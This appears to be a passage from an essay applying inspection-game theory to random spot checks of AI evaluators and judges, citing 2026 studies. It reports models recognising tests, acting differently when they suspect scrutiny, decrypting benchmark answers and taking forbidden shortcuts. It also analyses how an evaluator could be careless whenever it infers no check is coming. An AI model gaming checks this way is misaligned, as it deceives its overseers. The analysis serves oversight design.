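| Gain from a violation | Saved effort | Whatever training rewarded about the shortcut |
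| Penalty | Lost pay | A training update against such verdicts, or replacement of the model |

The last two rows are the least certain. A deployed model that no longer learns loses nothing when a spot check exposes a bad verdict. Spot checks can affect its behavior only if similar verdicts led to similar corrections during its earlier training, though they can also affect its successor if the results are used in later training.

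### What "strategic" means for a trained model

In the earlier models, the inspectee breaks a rule on purpose, but the theory can be applied to AI without deciding whether a model has purposes. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. One can infer from this a similar definition of strategic behaviour, in which an evaluator acts strategically if its errors depend on how likely a check seems, and merely errs if they don't. A developer could test for strategic behaviour by changing the apparent chance of a check and seeing whether the error rate changes.

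Agarwal and colleagues build an inspection game between two models in training. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a closer review. A persuasive wrong answer earns the solver an extra reward Ω, because training on human approval favours plausible answers. The solver receives r_A if a review finds the answer sound or if there is no review, and r_M if a review finds it wrong. The equilibrium audit probability is

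p = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

If Ω is 1 and the two rewards differ by 5, p is 1/5. A solver that is caught loses 5 but keeps the 1, so this is the same as the single encounter with a penalty factor of 4. Tsebelis's result also holds here, since the solver's error rate depends only on the auditor's rewards. Like the learning populations described earlier, the two models are not guaranteed to settle at the equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues use a separate program to adjust the rewards during training.

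In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one small language model (the solver) wrote Python programs and another (the auditor) tried to write a test that would expose a bug. Both could decline. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was declining 99.7% of the time about halfway through training. The rewards suggest a simple explanation, which is that declining carried no penalty even when the program was faulty, whereas a false alarm carried a penalty of 1 and an invalid test a penalty of 2. This is the verifier's dilemma again, produced by training alone. Agarwal and colleagues instead attribute the auditor's behavior to the solver's improvement, which left less to find, but that is only partly convincing because about 60% of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong at the end.

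With adjustable rewards, the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, partly because the solver learned to decline problems it would probably have got wrong. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with simple fixed rewards, but it solved fewer problems. Each result comes from a single training run.

The auditor in this experiment is the solver's inspector, but it is also an inspectee of the people who run the system. Agarwal and colleagues propose spot checks on the auditor. A judge would review every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of those it passes. The random draw would happen after the auditor has decided, and neither the auditor nor the solver would see it. If the judge found an error that the auditor had passed, both models could lose reward. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested this scheme, and they warn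 that it would deter errors only if the penalty is large enough and the judge is accurate enough on the answers it reviews.

The scheme also makes the error rate harder to estimate. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 80 of them wrong. The judge also reviews a random 45 of the 900 unflagged answers, or 5%, and finds two wrong. Of the 145 reviewed answers, 57% are wrong, but each reviewed unflagged answer represents 20 unflagged answers. A better estimate is therefore 80 + 2 · 20 = 120 wrong answers in 1,000, or 12%. With fewer random reviews, this estimate depends more on each one.

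The training method that Agarwal and colleagues used limits how far a developer can replace checks with a larger penalty. It compares eight answers to the same task and rescales the differences between their rewards. If seven answers earn the same reward and one incurs a penalty, the rescaled result is the same whether the penalty is 4 or 40. So a developer may not be able to raise the formula's b at will, even though they can set the penalty to any number. This follows from the arithmetic of the method, and the experiment did not test it.

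### Whether present evaluators cheat or merely err

The number of rechecks needed depends heavily on whether the model merely errs or acts strategically. Suppose it gives a million verdicts. If it merely errs, a few hundred random rechecks will measure its error rate, because the sample needed barely grows with the number of verdicts. If it acts strategically with a penalty factor of 4, deterrence requires 200,000 rechecks.

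*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) takes the first view, treating a model's mistakes as fixed, and examines how many human labels are needed to estimate their rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of a set of exam questions correctly. Checking 200 answers, drawn from each level of the model's stated confidence in proportion to the number of answers at that level, gave an estimate with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so using the confidence levels helped only a little.

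That method would be risky if it checked confident answers less often, because a strategic model could then avoid checks by claiming to be sure. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that AI agents overstate their confidence when reporting higher confidence wins them work. It proposes a scoring rule backed by audits. The rule's guarantees hold only if the chance of an audit doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The agents distorted their reports much less under this rule and a simpler one when they had help working out their payoffs. So their behaviour responds to incentives, though perhaps not reliably when they have to calculate the payoffs themselves.

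There is less evidence about AI judges in particular. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. They repeated the judgments with one sentence added to the instructions, saying that the judged model would be retrained if it scored low, shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high. The judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful responses that one judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%.

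That shift came from the sentence about release to millions of users, which should have made a judge who weighed consequences stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models have a trained tendency to avoid conflict and were not reasoning about consequences. The judges also had nothing at stake. A keyword search of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the bias. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but they include comparisons with no change, which somewhat overstates the pattern. The study is better evidence of a bias that depends on wording than of cheating. Rechecks would measure such a bias correctly only if the checked verdicts were made under the same instructions as the rest.

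Models can learn to think about being checked. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed the model o3 through a phase of training aimed only at making it more capable. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was taking one rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, the instructions forbade o3 to use code for its calculations. It wrote that there was no penalty if nobody could know, decided that somebody could inspect the conversation, and obeyed. An inspectee in an inspection game would reason the same way. But in many of the tests, misbehaviour stayed about as common or increased during this training, and o3 was taking tests rather than grading other models' work.

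*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to how they handled warnings and restrictions. But telling them what the evaluation was testing changed the results considerably, improving them if the description was right and worsening them if it was wrong. All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real work, whereas one would expect an inspectee that behaves well only when it suspects a check to do better in the tests.

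On the other side, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the model can tell roughly what the test is for from a line about measuring behaviour.

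*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tests deterrence directly. AI agents submitted claims that an auditor could verify, and checking a single randomly chosen type of claim kept safety outcomes about as good as checking everything. The paper attributes this to deterrence, but it finds no sharp audit threshold, whereas an inspection game with a calculating inspectee predicts one at 1/(1 + b). A gradual response is closer to what Rauhut and Junker found in people.

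This evidence suggests that when current AI judges give wrong verdicts, they are mostly making mistakes that vary with context, not cheating. Some recent models change their behaviour when something suggests a test, but none of these studies showed a judge giving worse verdicts because it expected no check. A developer who is unsure whether a judge is making mistakes or cheating should still choose which verdicts to check at random, since this gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate if the judge is making mistakes and some deterrence if it is cheating.

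### What carries over from the older models

Human inspectors had difficulty proving that they chose at random, and software removes that difficulty. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file of verdicts, which commits the developer to the file's contents without revealing them, and then use the next number from a public random-number service to select which verdicts to recheck. Anyone with access to the file could later confirm that the verdicts existed before the random number and that the developer didn't choose the sample. This would give outsiders, such as a regulator, the assurance that von Stengel sought from a public draw in a treaty.

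The proof does not show that anybody carried out the rechecks carefully. Expert reviewers cost money, so a developer whose evaluator has passed every check for a year is tempted to stop checking. The proof also affects the evaluator only if such information changes its behaviour. The rate of checks during training probably serves as the developer's commitment to the evaluator. This is an inference, which could be tested by training an evaluator at one rate of checks and then checking it at another.

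Several recent papers apply the theory of committed inspectors to these problems. Kim's *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using the kind of game behind the Los Angeles airport schedules to assign scarce reviewers, including those who audit the human feedback used in training. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies by assuming that agents settle on the equilibrium worst for the inspector. This suits AI evaluators better than Maschler's assumption that an indifferent inspectee does what the inspector would like, because nothing in training ensures that an indifferent evaluator will do so. The paper leaves for later work noisy or partial verification, which will often be needed for AI evaluators.

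*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI agent that chooses whether to act or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust or oversee. Oversight takes place only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so the agent has to submit to it voluntarily. A spot check doesn't require this, because the inspector can open any verdict in the file.

When an inspectee can see that the inspection budget is spent, violations become more likely, with AI evaluators as with treaties. Suppose a company buys 1,000 expert reviews a month and usually uses them up by the 20th. If the evaluator's instructions contain the date, or if it can read the review queue, it could become careless late in the month, when no check would expose it. The company can avoid this by deciding at random, independently for each verdict, whether to review it, as long as there is no monthly limit on reviews. It also helps the inspector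 if the model handles each verdict in a separate session with no record of earlier ones, because the model then never sees an inspection and can't count how many remain.

The developer may also check more often after a bad result. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) analyses providers who run AI models for others and put down a deposit, which they lose if caught cheating. In one example, the deposit was too small for any constant audit rate to deter cheating, but a rate that rose after suspicious results could deter it. Honest providers soon return to the low basic rate, so the extra audits cost little. A similar rule for AI evaluators would depend on the model, or the training process, connecting a verdict with later checks.

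### If the evaluator can recognise a check

All of this assumes that the inspectee cannot tell a check from ordinary work. Suppose instead that the evaluator recognises a check with probability d and mistakes ordinary work for a check with probability f. It gives careful verdicts whenever it suspects a check, so deterrence depends on the items that look ordinary. Among these, the odds of a check are p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − f), and a careless verdict gains 1 if there is no check and loses b if there is one. The evaluator therefore takes care over ordinary-looking items only if

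p(1 − d)/[(1 − p)(1 − f)] ≥ 1/b.

If d and f are both zero, this is the earlier condition that p must be at least 1/(1 + b). The next table illustrates the condition with a penalty factor of 4. None of its values for d and f come from measurements of AI evaluators.

| Checks recognised (d) | Ordinary work mistaken for a check (f) | Required share of checks (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 31% |
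| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 99% | 10% | 96% |
| 90% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |

An evaluator that recognises nine checks in ten, and mistakes one in ten ordinary items for a check, needs checks on 69% of its work instead of 20%. Keeping the rate at 20% would require a penalty factor of 36 instead of 4. The last row shows that suspicion by itself does no harm, because an evaluator that suspects a check 90% of the time, whether or not there is one, can't tell checks from ordinary items.

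Recognition also makes the error rate that the developer measures too low. Suppose the developer in the 69% example checks only 20% of 1,000 verdicts. The evaluator recognises 180 of the 200 checks and is careless on the other 20, so the developer finds a violation in 10% of checks. But the evaluator is careless on 720 of the 800 unchecked verdicts, or 90%. The developer would think the evaluator was fairly reliable and might well check less often.

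*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits because agents may learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny. The checks also need to look like the evaluator's ordinary work. An evaluator is most likely to recognise items the developer has planted, because someone had to write them or take them from a collection with known answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the public test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

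Drawing checks from finished verdicts, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, largely solves the problem. The model can't recognise a check when it gives its verdict, because nobody has yet decided whether to check it. The evaluator could still learn that some kinds of work are checked more often. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a model that infers from sensitive data that nobody is likely to log its actions. If privacy rules keep human reviewers away from medical conversations, the evaluator can give wrong verdicts on them with little risk of being caught. The developer has to draw checks from every kind of work or accept that cheating on some kinds won't be deterred.

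### How often models recognise tests

The measured rate at which AI models recognize tests has risen quickly. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

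Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice in 43% of the test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. The scores also came from an AI judge, so they depend on the kind of evaluator this section is about.

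The 96% figure should not be used as d in the formula, because the model could consider whether it was under evaluation without concluding that it was. The formula also needs f, the rate of false suspicion in ordinary work. The closest figures come from OpenAI, whose researchers confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of its internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These figures suggest that f is tiny, which would be bad for the inspector, but they concern other models and count only what the models wrote down.

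An AI evaluator should find a spot check of a single verdict much harder to recognize than a test of the whole model. A safety test typically puts the model in an invented situation with an obvious temptation, and may run for many steps, so it offers many clues that it is a test. An essay or program awaiting a grade looks much the same whether or not somebody will recheck the grade. This is an inference, and none of these studies measured d and f for single verdicts. A developer could measure them by mixing checked and unchecked items and asking the evaluator, or a program trained for the purpose, to tell them apart.

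Developers of safety tests have started to make the tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes tests in which a new model continues real conversations from an earlier model, with identifying details removed. One reason for doing this is that models sometimes recognise ordinary tests and behave differently. Spot checks on AI evaluators can be taken from their ordinary work for the same reason.

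### Copies of one model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, unlike a group of teaching assistants. If three independent graders are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three are copies that always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and always unanimous. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right. Rewarding graders for agreement is also more dangerous with copies than with students, because the copies already share any shortcut.

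The same applies if the trusted system is a close relative of the evaluator. Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that shared errors between similar models can undermine oversight. If the checking system shares a fraction s of the evaluator's errors, it exposes only the rest, and by inference from the single encounter the required rate becomes

p = 1/[(1 − s)(1 + b)].

If b is 4 and half of the errors are shared, p rises from 20% to 40%. If more than 80% are shared, even checking every verdict would not be enough.

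Using copies of one model does give the inspector an advantage, because catching one careless verdict can lead to a correction of every copy. A professor who catches one student learns little about the others. If the model gives 500 careless verdicts and the developer rechecks 1% of its work at random, the chance of missing all 500 is below 1%. Whether this deters carelessness again depends on training. An update after one bad verdict changes the model's general tendency only if the model learns to be careful on every kind of item, not just that one.

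### Judgments with no trusted answer

A spot check needs something to compare the verdict with. Programs have tests and exam questions have answer keys, but AI developers also want models to judge work whose quality even experts dispute. Suppose a model has to choose the better of two research proposals, and its verdict can be compared only with the choice of an expert panel. Suppose also that its careful verdicts match the panel's choice 60% of the time, while guesses match it half the time.

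Suppose, as before, that the effort of careful work counts as 1 and the penalty for a mismatch as 5. If careful work matches the experts 60% of the time and guessing 50%, the spot-check condition for human graders requires checking a share of 1/(0.1 · 5), or 200%, of the verdicts, so no amount of checking is enough. If careful work matched the experts 75% of the time, checking 80% of the verdicts would be enough. At a 60% match, the penalty would also fall on 40% of the model's careful verdicts. Training on such penalties would reward whatever predicts the experts' labels, which might be a fashionable topic or a confident style.

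The developer could check only the judgments that later prove right or wrong, for instance when somebody carries out a proposal. But an evaluator may guess which proposals those will be, since people tend to try the cheap and quick ones. More generally, a model can easily tell a computer program from a research proposal. If training has included checks on its verdicts about programs but never on its verdicts about research, good verdicts on programs are weak evidence about its verdicts on research.
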